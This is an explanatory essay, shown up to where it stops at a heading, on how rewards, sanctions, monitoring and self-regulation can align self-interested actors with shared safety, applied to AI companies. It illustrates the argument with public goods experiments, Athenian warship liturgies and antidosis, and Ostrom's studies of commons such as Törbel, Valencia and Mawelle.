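# Institutions that reward collectively oriented behaviour, and whether they can align self-interested actors with AI safety

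## Why self-interested actors neglect shared safety, and how institutions can change that

Social scientists use the word "institution" to mean a lasting set of rules about how people in a group should act, together with the means of upholding them. A tax office is one, and so is a fishing village's custom about whose turn it is at the best spot. Some institutions reward individuals for conduct that benefits everyone, or penalize them for conduct that harms everyone, so even people who care little about the group have a reason to behave well. Ancient Athens financed warships this way. A newer question is whether the same approach could get self-interested companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) to act as if they cared about everyone's safety.

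Groups often end up with too little safety even though hardly anyone opposes it. The usual explanation is a collective action problem, in which each actor gains by not contributing, though all would be better off if all contributed. The group typically fails to provide a public good, a benefit that everyone receives whether or not they helped provide it, such as clean air. Someone who takes the benefit without contributing is a free rider. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, applies this to AI. A company pays for its safety measures but cannot capture most of the benefit, and it can hope to rely on the precautions of others.

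The fit is imperfect, as they acknowledge. Some safety research also makes AI systems more capable, which gives a company private reasons to do the work and to keep the results to itself. Calling safety everybody's job is also risky when only a few frontier AI companies, the ones that develop the most capable models, can do much of it.

### The public goods game

Economists have a laboratory version of the problem. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, put students into anonymous groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens. All four decided at the same moment how many tokens to keep and how many to put into a common project. The experimenters multiplied whatever the project received by 1.6 and split it equally, so a player who gave one token got 0.4 of a token back, and each of the other three got 0.4 as well. A player who gives *g* tokens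 therefore ends the round with

20 − *g* + 0.4 × (all four gifts added together).

If every player gives either everything or nothing, the possible results are these:

| Players who give all 20 tokens | Each giver ends with | Each keeper ends with |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | – |
| 3 | 24 | 44 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 |
| 0 | – | 20 |

If all four players give their 20 tokens, each ends up with 32, compared with 20 if nobody gives. But if one player free rides while the other three give everything, the free rider ends up with 44 and the others with 24 each. Whatever the others do, a player earns 12 tokens more by keeping all 20 than by giving them, because a player who gives 20 gets only 8 of them back.

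A purely selfish player would give nothing from the first round, but most real players start by giving something. Fehr and Gächter cite a survey of twelve such experiments in which players gave an average of 40 to 60 percent of their tokens in the opening rounds. By the final round, 73 percent of the 1,042 participants gave nothing. In Fehr and Gächter's own ten-round sessions, 75 percent of players gave nothing at the end when the groups changed every round, and 53 percent gave nothing when the same four people stayed together.

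Their explanation is that many people are conditional cooperators, who give as long as others do and stop when they find they are paying for free riders. If that is right, an institution may be able to sustain cooperation by keeping selfish people from free riding, without having to make them generous. When the experimenters let players pay to punish one another, giving jumped immediately, and it dropped just as quickly in groups that later lost the option. People who share pastures and fisheries have long used similar penalties.

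### When complying pays

The same sort of calculation applies outside the laboratory. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, set aside theories about what makes criminals distinctive and assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of their time. On this view, offenders have the same basic motives as other people but different costs and benefits.

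Turned round, this gives a condition for keeping a rule. Someone who complies bears the cost of complying and collects whatever private benefit and reward come with it. Someone who does not comply saves the cost but runs a risk of detection, and then of a sanction: a cost that others impose for breaking a rule, such as a fine, exclusion or public blame. So complying pays when

private benefit + reward + (chance of detection × sanction) ≥ cost of complying.

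Suppose a pre-release safety test would cost a company $10 million and return $3 million by catching some faults that would have driven customers away. If everyone else together gains more than $7 million from the test, it is worth running for society, but the company will skip it if left alone. If the test returned $12 million to the company, no institution would be needed. Similarly, Blomquist and colleagues point out that a powerful state may provide a global public good for its own reasons, whatever others contribute. With a return of $3 million, something has to supply the missing $7 million. A $7 million reward would do so, as would a $14 million fine for skipping the test if the chance of detection were 50%, or a $70 million fine if it were 10%.

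Those two fines would probably not deter equally in practice, even though they are equivalent on paper. According to Nagin's *Deterrence*, research on crime indicates that the certainty of being caught deters people more effectively than the severity of the punishment. Also, a company with assets of 50 cannot pay a fine of 70.

How well rewards work also depends on detecting cheating. If every company that appears to have run the test receives a prize of 4, a company that fakes the test loses the prize only if it is caught. With a one-in-ten chance of being caught, the prize adds only 0.4 to the incentive to test honestly.

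Much therefore depends on monitoring, which means checking whether people follow a rule. Rivals who distrust each other need verification, which is monitoring good enough that they all accept its result. Without it, a company may refuse to pause for a test because it suspects that its competitor will use the time to get ahead.

Because a company is made up of many actors, the condition also has to hold for whoever actually makes the decision. A fine on the firm may mean little to a manager whose bonus depends on the release date and who expects to leave before an investigation ends.

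### Changing behaviour, changing the people, changing what they want

An institution can supply the missing 7, which changes the company's behaviour but leaves everyone in it as selfish as before. It can also change who works there, or what the people there want. While the institution is running, an outside observer can't tell these effects apart, because the company runs the test in every case.

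*Can Formal Institutions Lead to the Spillover Effect of Cooperation?* (Mekvabishvili, 2021) tested whether people keep cooperating after the incentive is removed. Participants in Georgia played ten rounds of a public goods game under an automatic inspection scheme. Each player faced a 90 percent chance of inspection in each round and, if inspected, a 90 percent chance of losing two tokens for every token held back. Holding back a token was worth 0.625 to the player but carried an expected penalty of 1.62, so the compliance condition was easily met. Players gave 92 percent of their tokens. In the ten rounds after inspections stopped, they gave an average of 8.8 tokens out of 20, compared with 14.1 in groups that had never been inspected.

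Some of that gap may have other causes. The comparison groups were unusually generous by international standards, and they played only ten rounds, whereas the inspected groups were in rounds eleven to twenty. But the result is consistent with crowding out, in which a payment or fine weakens a person's own wish to do good. Researchers have looked for this effect mainly in blood donation.

Other experiments have found the opposite. In *Spillover Effects of Institutions on Cooperative Behavior, Preferences, and Beliefs*, Engl, Riedl and Weber (2021) had groups play two identical public goods games side by side. In only one of the games, anyone who gave less than a set minimum lost all income from that game for the round. Giving also rose in the unregulated game, by roughly 30 to 40 percent as much as in the regulated one. After the rule was removed, people who had played under it still gave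 more, even to strangers. They also expected others to give more and were more willing to match what others gave. In *Habits of Virtue*, Peysakhovich and Rand attribute such effects to habit, arguing that people get used to the behaviour that usually benefits them under their institutions and carry it into situations those institutions do not cover.

It is unclear why the findings conflict. One possible explanation is that players in the two-game experiment kept practising voluntary giving in the second game while the rule operated in the first, whereas Mekvabishvili's players could not see one another give freely until the inspections ended. These experiments were short, and they show only that a change of motive is possible.

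Institutions also affect who joins and stays, not only how members behave. The evidence on this effect, called selection, comes from closer to real careers. *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* (Barfort, Harmon and colleagues, 2018) studied Danish students of law, economics and political science, the fields that supply much of the country's civil service. The students won money by guessing the roll of a die, but reported their guess only after seeing the roll, so anyone could cheat and nobody could prove it. Students who put public administration among their top two career choices cheated 10 percentage points less than the others. Their answers to questions about hypothetical salaries implied that higher public pay would attract more of the dishonest students. *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* (Hanna and Wang, 2017) found the reverse pattern in India, where students who cheated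 on a task were more likely to want government jobs. Cheating on the task also predicted corrupt behaviour among serving civil servants. Public service does not seem to attract honest people in itself, and much probably depends on what the job offers a dishonest person.

Selecting employees who value a project's success lets an employer pay smaller bonuses. *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, by Besley and Ghatak, models an employer who cannot observe effort and can pay a bonus only for success. The employee's effort, which is also the probability of success, equals the bonus plus the value the employee places on success. Suppose the employer values success at 0.6 and the employee does not have a much better offer elsewhere. If the employee cares only about money, the best bonus for the employer is 0.3, and the project succeeds 30 percent of the time. If the employee values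 success at 0.2, the best bonus falls to 0.2 and the project succeeds 40 percent of the time.

The differences appear when safety becomes more expensive or enforcement ends. Suppose the safety test now causes a delay costing 100 instead of 10, while the fine remains 14 and the chance of detection one half. The left side of the condition still adds up to 10, so a company that complied only because complying paid will stop. Employees who care about the outcome may keep insisting on the test, and if the regulator closes, they are the only protection left. But these employees can resign, their managers can replace them, and people devoted to a mission can persuade themselves that it requires skipping the test.

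The philosopher Philip Pettit has argued that designers should build rules around ordinary people who are willing to comply, rather than the worst knave they can imagine. Tena-Sánchez (2011) sets out the reasoning in *Exploring Mechanisms of Institutional Design wich Promote Compliance*. People who comply only because of sanctions will break a rule whenever they think they can escape detection, and they nearly always have such opportunities. Very harsh penalties may also keep conscientious people out of a field, and very high rewards may draw in the greedy. Pettit would first screen people and options, then apply mild sanctions that do not insult those who meant to comply anyway, and reserve severe ones for repeat offenders. This approach seems sound for most regulation, but less reassuring where a single offence could be catastrophic, because severe sanctions would apply only after a repeat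 offence.

### The levers

Institutions have fairly few tools for changing behaviour. Money is the most direct, since a payment raises the reward for complying and a subsidy lowers the cost. Institutions can also offer esteem, the good opinion of others, which people will work and pay for. Esteem costs little to give, but it needs an audience that can distinguish good conduct from the appearance of it. Sanctions can be inexpensive if the threat alone is enough, although someone still has to monitor behaviour.

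A group supplies membership benefits, such as a licence to practise or access to a market, only to its members, so anyone expelled loses them. Immunity protects people from the punishment they might otherwise face for disclosing a danger, so they have less reason to stay silent. Shared exposure means that one member's accident damages every other member of the industry, which gives competitors a selfish reason to watch one another and put pressure on whoever is careless.

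Bodies other than the state can also use these tools. An occupation can adopt a professional code, which sets out its members' duties in writing and may or may not be enforced. Under self-regulation, an industry or profession sets its own rules and enforces them on its members. A self-regulatory organisation is a private body, run or funded by an industry, that has legal power over its members and is overseen by a government agency. Self-regulation is attractive because insiders know where to look for problems, but it risks conflicts of interest because they judge their colleagues or pay the people who do.

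### Why safety is harder than most public goods

Players in the laboratory game learn after every round how much their group gave. Contributions to safety can rarely be observed this way, because failures are rare. Suppose that skipping a test doubles the yearly chance of a serious accident, from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. After ten years, about 99 percent of the companies that ran the test will have had no accident, as will about 98 percent of those that skipped it. An insurer or regulator who relies on accident records cannot tell which companies ran the test. Effort is also hard to observe directly. An outsider can count the tests a company ran, but will struggle to find out whether its staff chose tests they expected the product to pass.

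The harm also falls largely on people outside the industry. If an accident does 10,000 of damage to the public and the company is worth 500, the skipped test adds an expected loss of 10 a year for the public and at most 0.5 for the company. This limits what cooperation among companies can achieve. In the game, the four players who decide are the same four who benefit. In an industry, companies can keep every promise they make to one another while the people at risk have no say in their decisions.

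### The evidence from ten cases

Ten cases help show whether the levers work in practice. Five are old or come from outside ordinary business: the Athenian duty to pay for warships, the shared use of pastures and waters, blood donation, the codes of doctors and engineers, and scientists' decisions to hold back dangerous research. Three are closer to the situation of AI companies: air safety reports and whistleblower awards, the nuclear and chemical industries' attempts to regulate themselves, and the private regulator of American brokers. The last two concern AI companies themselves: firms with a legal structure meant to put a mission before profit, and the attempt in 2026 to agree on a slower pace.

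These cases were selected because each links a private gain or loss to conduct that mainly benefits others, and together they cover all the levers. Their records are also detailed enough to show who monitored behaviour and what went wrong. Requiring such records favours institutions that survived. A village whose grazing rules collapsed after three summers has usually left no archive, and few people write the history of a trade association that folded. The share of successes among well-known institutions is therefore a poor guide to a new one's chance of success. Breakdowns inside long-lived institutions are more informative, as are comparisons between industries that tried similar rules under different conditions.

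## Ancient Athens: honour and legal duty for the rich who paid for warships

Classical Athens (479–322 BC) did not tax the income of its ordinary citizens, and it required its richest residents to organise and pay for many public services. These duties were called liturgies. About a hundred a year were for religious festivals and covered choruses, torch races and banquets. The trierarchy cost more and fell only on citizens. A trierarch equipped, maintained and commanded a trireme, a warship with about 170 oarsmen, for a year. The city owned the hull and was supposed to supply the gear and the crew's basic pay, but the trierarch often paid for repairs, good rowers and any wages the city failed to pay.

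An expensive trierarchy cost about 5,000 drachmas in the fourth century. A skilled workman earned roughly one drachma a day in the late fifth century and two or two and a half by the 320s, so the cost equalled 2,000 to 5,000 days of his wages. According to Cecchet's *Tax Evaders in Classical Athens?*, most historians think that 1,200 to 1,500 of some 30,000 male citizens were rich enough to owe liturgies. Many put the wealth threshold near three talents, or 18,000 drachmas, though historians disagree about whether Athens had a fixed one. The fleet protected all of these rich men whether or not they paid, so each was tempted to free ride.

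### From nomination to the harbour

When the Assembly of citizens voted to send out a fleet, the city's ten generals named the trierarchs. Dockyard officials gave them hulls and gear. The trierarchs manned and launched their ships and brought them to a pier in the harbour for trials and inspection. After serving, a trierarch could claim two years off.

Gabrielsen (2026), in *Fleet Dispatches in Fourth-Century BC Athens*, reconstructs these steps largely from an inscription about an expedition to the Adriatic in 325/4. The first three trierarchs to reach the mole would receive gold crowns worth 500, 300 and 200 drachmas, and a herald would announce the awards at a festival. Anyone who disobeyed the decree owed 10,000 drachmas, and the officials responsible for the fines owed the same amount if the offenders did not pay. The Council of Five Hundred, which ran the navy, had to meet on the mole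 until the fleet left, and would receive a crown worth 1,000 drachmas if it supervised well.

Even the first crown repaid only a tenth of the cost of an expensive trierarchy. The fine was a much stronger financial incentive. Under the compliance condition, a 10,000-drachma fine outweighs a 5,000-drachma cost once the chance of having to pay the fine exceeds one half. The Council sat at the quayside, so it could easily notice a missing ship.

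But some trierarchs did much more than was needed to avoid the fine. The speaker of *On the Trierarchic Crown*, a speech from around 360 BC attributed to the politician Demosthenes, claims that he bought the ship's gear himself and paid the highest wages for the best rowers. Trierarchs who missed that year's deadline faced arrest, which explains his hurry but not his lavish spending. He was asking the Council for the crown awarded for the first ship ready, which his rivals wanted to share.

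### What gratitude could buy

Public gratitude was also useful in court. Large juries of ordinary citizens decided lawsuits, and rich litigants reminded them of past generosity. In *Defense Against A Charge Of Taking Bribes*, which the speechwriter Lysias composed for a client in about 403, the defendant lists his spending so that the jurors will know what kind of man he is. The list begins with 3,000 drachmas for a tragic chorus and 2,000 for another festival two months later. He argues that he would have to be mad to take bribes against the city after spending his inheritance on it in pursuit of distinction. He also claims that the law required less than a quarter of what he gave.

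Another of Lysias's clients was franker. Cecchet recounts that he told the court he had served as trierarch five times, and performed other liturgies, so that the people would favour him if he ever got into trouble. For such men a liturgy was partly insurance, which made the reward much larger than the gold in a crown. But it also made trials less fair, because anyone with a good case against a generous man had to overcome the jury's gratitude.

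### Antidosis: take the duty or exchange estates

The generals could tell when a ship was late, but they could not check a man's wealth because Athens had no official land register. A procedure called antidosis, or "exchange", drew on what rich men knew about each other's wealth. A nominee could challenge someone he believed to be richer, who then had to take over the duty or exchange estates with him. If they could not agree, a jury decided which of them should serve.

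Suppose the generals nominate Ariston, who owns 24,000 drachmas, for a trierarchy costing 5,000. If he serves, he keeps 19,000. He challenges Bion instead. If Bion swaps, Ariston receives Bion's estate and pays for the ship out of it. Leaving honour and the courts aside, the outcome depends on what Bion really owns:

| Bion's real fortune | Bion keeps, if he serves | Bion keeps, if he swaps | Bion's better choice | Ariston then keeps |
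|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42,000 | 37,000 | 24,000 | serve | 24,000 |
| 26,000 | 21,000 | 24,000 | swap | 21,000 |
| 18,000 | 13,000 | 24,000 | swap | 13,000 |

Ariston gains from the challenge in the first two cases and loses in the third. Because he gains only if Bion is richer, he has a reason to use what he has learned about Bion's wealth as a neighbour or business partner, and a reason not to challenge people at random. Bion's answer also reveals information about his wealth. If he would rather serve than exchange his property for Ariston's 24,000 drachmas, he must own more than 29,000.

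Economists have modelled antidosis as a screening mechanism, a procedure that sorts people by which option they choose. In the model, the challenged man chooses between an exchange and a trial. He never concedes, because a jury might let him off and losing leaves him no worse off than conceding. A man poorer than his challenger prefers the exchange, so those who insist on a trial tend to be richer. Jurors who want to decide correctly can take this into account, and so need a smaller visible gap in wealth to rule against the challenged man.

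Bion can profit from the exchange if he hides part of his fortune. Suppose he keeps 24,000 of his 42,000 drachmas with a banker nobody knows about. He hands over 18,000 in land, receives Ariston's 24,000 and ends up with 48,000. Antidosis therefore needed a way to establish what each man owned.

*Against Phaenippus*, a court speech from the 320s, describes the checks. The speaker wanted Phaenippus to replace him in the Three Hundred, a group of rich citizens who advanced the war tax for everyone else. After naming Phaenippus at a session held by the generals, he took friends to Phaenippus's farm and led them around its boundary, which was about seven kilometres long. He found none of the stone pillars that marked mortgages. He sealed the buildings, posted guards and invited Phaenippus to inspect his own property. Each man had to swear to deliver an honest inventory within three days, covering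 everything he owned except silver mines, which were exempt. By the speaker's account, Phaenippus broke the seals, carried off the barley and produced his inventory a month late, along with previously unmentioned debts of more than three talents.

Phaenippus's reply has not survived. Jurors had no public records with which to check the two inventories, as Apostolakis (2006) stresses in *The Rhetoric of an Antidosis*, so a persuasive speech could matter as much as a man's actual wealth. Historians also dispute whether estates ever changed hands. Some think a real exchange would have been impractical, and that the procedure only compared two fortunes. Apostolakis believes exchanges could happen, citing a passage in Lysias and a fifth-century decree from the district of Ikarion, but he thinks few people chose one by the fourth century. The threat of an exchange may still have worked, as long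 as the challenged man believed his challenger would go through with it.

### Volunteers in one period, evaders in another

*The Athenian Trierarchy* (Kaiser, 2007) analyses the system as a game of asymmetric information, in which some players know things that others do not. Kaiser assesses how well the Athenians met the conflicting goals of efficiency, feasibility and a balanced budget. The game has several equilibria, or patterns of behaviour in which nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. Citizens volunteer in some equilibria and avoid the duty in others.

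A simple example, separate from Kaiser's model, shows how the same rules can support both patterns. Suppose serving costs a rich man 5,000 drachmas, while evading costs him 1,000 in precautions, such as selling land in a hurry, and also damages his standing. The disgrace is proportional to the share of his peers who serve, and is as bad as losing 6,000 drachmas if all of them do. When 90 percent serve, evading is as bad as losing 6,400 drachmas in total, so he is better off serving. That total falls to 2,200 when only 20 percent serve, so he hides his money. Either pattern can last, because each man's best choice depends on what he expects the others to do.

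A shock might then shift a city from one pattern to the other. Cecchet quotes a speech by a trierarch who said that after Athens lost its fleet in 405, most of his colleagues were glad to be rid of the duty, regretted what they had already spent and tried to conceal the rest of their wealth. But they had also just lost a war, and some may simply have had less to give.

### How the burden slid off the richest

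Cash was easier to hide than land. One litigant accused his opponent of keeping money in a bank to escape liturgies, and said the man had given his daughter a dowry of 10,000 drachmas but had never performed a public service. Another said that his opponent's father had sold land and workshops for the same reason. These are accusations by enemies in court, and a man might also sell land to invest the proceeds. Cecchet doubts that many families gave up their estates to avoid a liturgy, because land also carried prestige.

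Lawsuits were a second weakness, at least according to Demosthenes. He complained in 351 that Athens waited for bad news before it appointed trierarchs and heard their antidosis claims, and so missed its chance to act. The historian David Pritchard accepts this and blames quarrelling trierarchs for the navy's poor record before 340. Gabrielsen replies that Demosthenes was promoting his own naval reform and had every reason to make the existing system look hopeless. For the Adriatic expedition, courts were to hear exemption claims on the second and fifth of the month, and ships were due at the mole before the tenth. This timetable is good evidence that the Athenians took delay seriously, though it does not prove that the ships were on time. It is also weaker evidence about the years before 340, because it dates from fifteen years later.

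A trierarch could also hire someone to serve in his place. In *On the Trierarchic Crown*, the speaker accuses his rivals of hiring whoever would serve for the lowest price, and warns that hired captains profit by plunder, for which other Athenians suffer reprisals abroad. *Medias the Risk Manager* offers a more sympathetic reading, in which a fixed-price contract protected a trierarch and his fellow contributors from unpredictable costs. The trierarch also remained legally responsible if the hired man failed. This is a fair defence of the finances, but it does not answer the complaint about plunder, because a captain who had agreed to a low price still had a reason to plunder.

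Athens itself made the duty less personal, first by letting two men share a ship. In 358/7, a law proposed by Periander put 1,200 men into twenty groups of sixty, called symmories, to share the costs. In *On the Crown*, a speech of 330 defending his career, Demosthenes says that up to sixteen men were sharing the cost of one ship while the richest paid little or nothing. Equal shares are enough to produce much of this imbalance. Split sixteen ways, a 5,000-drachma trierarchy costs each man about 312 drachmas, which is 1.7 percent of a three-talent fortune but only 0.17 percent of a thirty-talent one. Demosthenes had earlier accused some trierarchs of collecting a full talent from the other contributors, hiring a replacement for that sum and paying nothing themselves.

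Demosthenes' reform of 340 BC assessed men in proportion to their property and moved most or all of the cost to the three hundred richest. Someone who had been one of sixteen contributors to a single ship might now have to provide two ships alone. Demosthenes says that rich men offered him an enormous bribe to drop the law, and that when an opponent prosecuted him over it, fewer than a fifth of the jurors voted against him. He also claims that throughout the following war no trierarch appealed for relief and no ship was abandoned at sea. He was praising his own law, so these claims deserve some suspicion. His account of who opposed it is easier to believe, since the richest had the most to lose.

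### Honour or compulsion

Historians disagree about how much honour motivated the rich. Some see them as willing competitors who ran the system largely for their own prestige. Matthew Christ, who has studied evasion in the court speeches, thinks that avoiding liturgies was very common. Most scholars call the duty semi-voluntary. Cecchet leans towards compulsion, arguing that official appointment, public pressure and fear of an antidosis left little room for choice. The speeches cannot settle the question, because speakers exaggerated both their own generosity and their opponents' meanness. They fit best with the view that compulsion secured the minimum and honour produced the extra spending and speed. They do not show whether the threat of fines also weakened anyone's goodwill, as payment may do among blood donors.

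The economist Geoffrey Brennan and the philosopher Philip Pettit set out a general theory of honour as an incentive in *The Economy of Esteem* (2004). They argue that people earn esteem by doing better than their audience expects of someone in their position, and cannot buy it outright. The audience therefore has to know who did what. Once nearly everyone meets a standard, meeting it earns little praise, although falling short still brings shame.

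Much of the Athenian record suggests that esteem motivated people far less when others could not see what an individual had done, as with cash in a bank or a one-sixteenth share in a ship. A crown went to a named man for a ship that people had watched him prepare. According to Demosthenes, the city announced crowns in the theatre to encourage the audience to serve in their turn. He also complained that members of the new groups that shared the cost of a ship had stopped calling themselves trierarchs and used the word "contributors" instead.

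Brennan and Pettit also expect people who openly chase esteem to lose it, since an audience thinks less of a good deed done for applause. Demosthenes relied on that reaction in *Against Meidias* when he mocked a rich enemy for boring every Assembly with boasts about his public services. Yet the Athenians were unusually tolerant of ambition. Lysias's client told a jury that he had spent his inheritance in pursuit of distinction, and expected this to help his case. The decree of 325/4 complimented the winners by describing their crowns as proof of their *philotimia*, or love of honour.

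## Shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation: users who police one another

Athens could appoint trierarchs and fine them because it was a state. Villagers who share a pasture, a fishing ground or a canal have often had to manage with little help from government. Economists call these common-pool resources, meaning that it is difficult to keep people out and that whatever one person takes is no longer there for the others. Each user gains by taking a little more and leaving the upkeep to everybody else.

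In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, the ecologist Garrett Hardin (1968) gave the best-known argument that such sharing must fail. A herdsman who adds an animal to a pasture open to all keeps the whole profit from it but bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing. So he adds another, and every other herdsman reasons the same way. Hardin concluded that "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all." A decade later he named private enterprise and socialism as the only alternatives.

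In *Governing the Commons*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990) argued that users could also make and enforce rules themselves. Part of her case against relying on the state was arithmetic. She imagined two herders who each earn 10 if both limit their animals, and nothing if both overgraze. If only one overgrazes, he earns 11 and the other loses 1. An official who always fined overgrazers 2 would solve the problem. But suppose he makes mistakes, letting some overgrazers off and fining some innocent herders. A herder whose neighbour keeps to the limit can then expect to earn:

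| How often the official judges correctly | If the herder keeps to the limit | If the herder overgrazes |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 9 |
| 80% | 9.6 | 9.4 |
| 70% | 9.4 | 9.6 |

The official has to be right about who is overgrazing more than 75 percent of the time for the fines to prevent it. At 70 percent, both herders overgraze and the fines leave each with an average loss of 1.4, so they would be better off without him. Herders who use the same meadow every year are more likely than the official to know who is cheating.

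Hardin's logic holds for a pasture without rules. Cole and Ostrom (2012), in *Property Systems and Rights in Natural Resources*, point out that he was describing open access, where anyone may graze, not land that a defined group owns in common. Hardin later wrote, in Econlib's *The Tragedy of the Commons*, that an "unmanaged" commons ends in ruin, which leaves open when users can manage one.

### Törbel: no more cows than the hay will feed

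Törbel is a village of about 600 people in the Swiss canton of Valais. Its families own their fields and hay meadows privately but share the high summer pasture. A regulation of 1517 barred citizens from sending more cows to this pasture than they could feed during the winter. The anthropologist Robert Netting, whose fieldwork Ostrom used, reported in the 1970s that the villagers still enforced the rule.

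A family with enough hay for four cows could send four to the common pasture. It could not buy six more in spring, fatten them on the common grass and sell them in autumn. The rule therefore limited the whole herd to the number the valley's hay could feed. That number might not match what the alp could sustain, but no family could raise it quickly, and neighbours could judge roughly how much hay a family had.

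A local official fined anyone who exceeded the quota and kept half of each fine. The village had to count the cows on arrival anyway, because each family's share of the summer's cheese depended on how many it had sent. Herdsmen also looked after all the animals together, so the official did not have to search for extra cows.

Articles that the villagers signed in 1483 also barred outsiders from gaining rights to the alp merely by buying land in Törbel. The cattle owners met every year to elect officials and discuss the rules, and they owed maintenance work, such as repairing paths and avalanche damage, roughly in proportion to the number of cows they had. For timber, a forester marked the trees, and teams from the households cut them and piled the logs into roughly equal stacks. A lottery then decided who got which stack, so anyone who divided the logs unfairly risked drawing a bad stack.

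Ostrom found few reports of overused alpine meadows in Switzerland, and some of the exceptions were pastures that several villages shared without joint rules. About thirty years after her book, Tobias Haller and colleagues gave the same broad picture in their introduction to a comparative volume on Swiss commons, describing pastures and forests managed in common for centuries. The rules may not be the only explanation, though, because in Törbel late marriage and emigration also limited the number of people who needed the land until the nineteenth century.

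### Valencia: the next farmer in line

In May 1435, 84 farmers who took water from two canals near Valencia met in a monastery to agree on shares, maintenance, officials and fines. Their successors still run the canals. When the river is low, as it usually is, water passes along each canal in a fixed order. When a farmer's turn comes, he opens his gate and takes as much as he needs, with no time limit, provided he wastes none. If he is not ready, he waits for the next round.

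The next farmer is therefore usually close by, tending his fields near the canal. He wants the farmer ahead of him to finish, and will notice if that farmer wastes water. The farmer ahead will notice if the next one opens his gate too early, so neither has to be paid to keep watch.

In Valencia, farmers pay ditch-riders to patrol the canals. Each canal's elected head, called a syndic, supervises them. He must farm land on the canal himself and can lose his post if he handles the water unfairly. Every Thursday the syndics of seven canals sit as a water court outside the Apostles' Door of the city's cathedral. The presiding officer questions the parties in public, without lawyers, and the court decides on the spot. The syndic whose canal is involved takes no part in the decision.

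Books of fines survive from Castellón, a nearby district with a similar system. Officials recorded 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. Guards brought about two-thirds of the cases and farmers the rest, and about two-thirds of the people fined in a year offended only once. Ostrom estimated that roughly 1,000 households each had 25 chances a year to steal water. The roughly 200 recorded thefts amount to 0.8 percent of those 25,000 chances. Guards must have missed some thefts, but even if they missed nine in ten, farmers took only 8 percent of their chances to steal.

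### Why small fines can be enough

Becker's theory of crime makes this record puzzling. Stealing water in a dry season might save a whole crop, but the usual fine in Castellón was a few pennies at most. The accuser received a third of the fine and the syndic received the rest, so the money alone gave a farmer little reason to report a theft.

Ostrom borrowed her explanation from the political scientist Margaret Levi, who studied why people pay taxes. Levi used the term quasi-voluntary compliance because most taxpayers will pay if others do, and enforcement reassures them that others are paying. On this account, a farmer who watches the canal and catches nobody still benefits, because he learns that others are keeping the rules too. A thief who gets caught learns that other thieves probably will be as well, and he loses some of his reputation among people he will deal with for the rest of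 his life. A heavy fine on a neighbour who broke the rules once, in a desperate week, might only make him resentful.

Persistent offenders need stronger penalties. The clearest examples of this in Ostrom's book come from Japanese mountain villages, which the political scientist Margaret McKean studied. Many of them closed their common land except on set days, so anyone found there at other times was plainly breaking the rules. Guards called detectives patrolled on horseback in pairs. An occasional offender handed over some cash or sake, which the detective kept for his own entertainment. The village also confiscated the harvest and held the offender's tools and horse until he paid a fine. Fines rose steeply for serious or repeated offences, and the village could shun or banish the worst offenders.

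Detectives also used judgement. One in Hirano found thirty people, including the heads of leading households, cutting poles on closed land. They needed the poles to save their vegetables and thought the headman had set the opening day too late. Their penalty was a donation to the village school. This may have been a sensible response to a badly chosen date, or leniency towards people whom a guard could not easily punish.

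### Mawelle: a good rule that officials overrode

The fishers of Mawelle, on the southern coast of Sri Lanka, also had ingenious rules. They fished from the beach with nets half a mile long, and had room for only two at a time. The harbour side produced the biggest catches, and the first haul of the morning was usually the best. The fishers therefore used the nets in a fixed order that gave each one a turn at dawn on both sides. The anthropologist Paul Alexander lived there for two years and never saw a dispute about the order, although three men were murdered in the village during his stay.

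The rotation worked well with about 20 nets, but it gave families a reason to build more. Each net had eight shares, so a man with one share received 1/160 of the village's catch. If two sons split that share, each got 1/320. If one of them instead took a share in a twenty-first net, he got 1/168, nearly twice as much, while the income from every existing share fell by about 5 percent.

A 1933 law should have stopped this by limiting the village to the nets already in use, of which 32 were registered, but officials did not enforce it. After a new road and an ice factory raised the price of fresh fish, the number of nets reached 71 by 1945. An official then agreed to a limit of 77, which slowed the growth until the 1960s. Two faction leaders then used their connections to members of parliament to register 24 more nets. The other fishers tried to skip the newcomers by restarting the sequence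 early. This led to a brawl at sea in 1966, and police stayed for weeks to make sure the new nets got their turns. By 1971 there were about 100 nets, and each was cast on average only seven times a year.

The fishers understood what was happening, and most wanted a limit. They could enforce the order of the nets among themselves but could not refuse entry to someone with a friend in government.

### Eight principles, and a test of them

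Ostrom compared long-lived arrangements with failures such as Mawelle. The rules differed greatly from place to place, so she looked for more general features and proposed eight "design principles", which she called speculative. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, later examined 91 studies that bore on them. They rated each study's support from 1 to 5, and the average was 3.73, a little below "moderately supportive". They also coded 77 individual cases, splitting three of the principles in two. Their counts show how often each feature was present in successful and failed cases:

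| Principle | Successes that had it | Failures that had it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Everyone knows who may use the resource | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 |
| 1. The resource has clear boundaries | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 |
| 2. The rules suit local conditions | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 |
| 2. What users receive matches what they contribute | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| 3. Most users can help change the rules | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 |
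| 4. Someone monitors the users and the resource | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 |
| 4. The monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 |
| 5. Penalties start low and rise | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 |
| 6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 |
| 7. The government lets users make their own rules | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 |
| 8. In larger systems, local groups belong to wider ones | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 |

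The totals vary because many case studies did not mention every principle. The gap is widest for monitors who answer to the users. Simply having monitors mattered less, since ten failed cases had them too. In one forest in Nepal, for example, households paid two guards themselves and supervised their work. In another, the local authorities paid the guards, the users did not supervise them, and people were starting to take too much timber.

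The 31 studies that never mentioned Ostrom's principles supported them slightly more than the 60 that did. This is some evidence against the concern that researchers who knew her theory were quicker to notice its principles in places that were doing well. It is harder to tell whether the principles cause good outcomes or result from them. A study of 95 Indian forests linked guards to worse forest conditions, apparently because villagers hired guards after a forest had deteriorated. Similarly, a healthy pasture could make it easier for people to meet, share the work and settle disputes.

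### Talk and punishment in the laboratory

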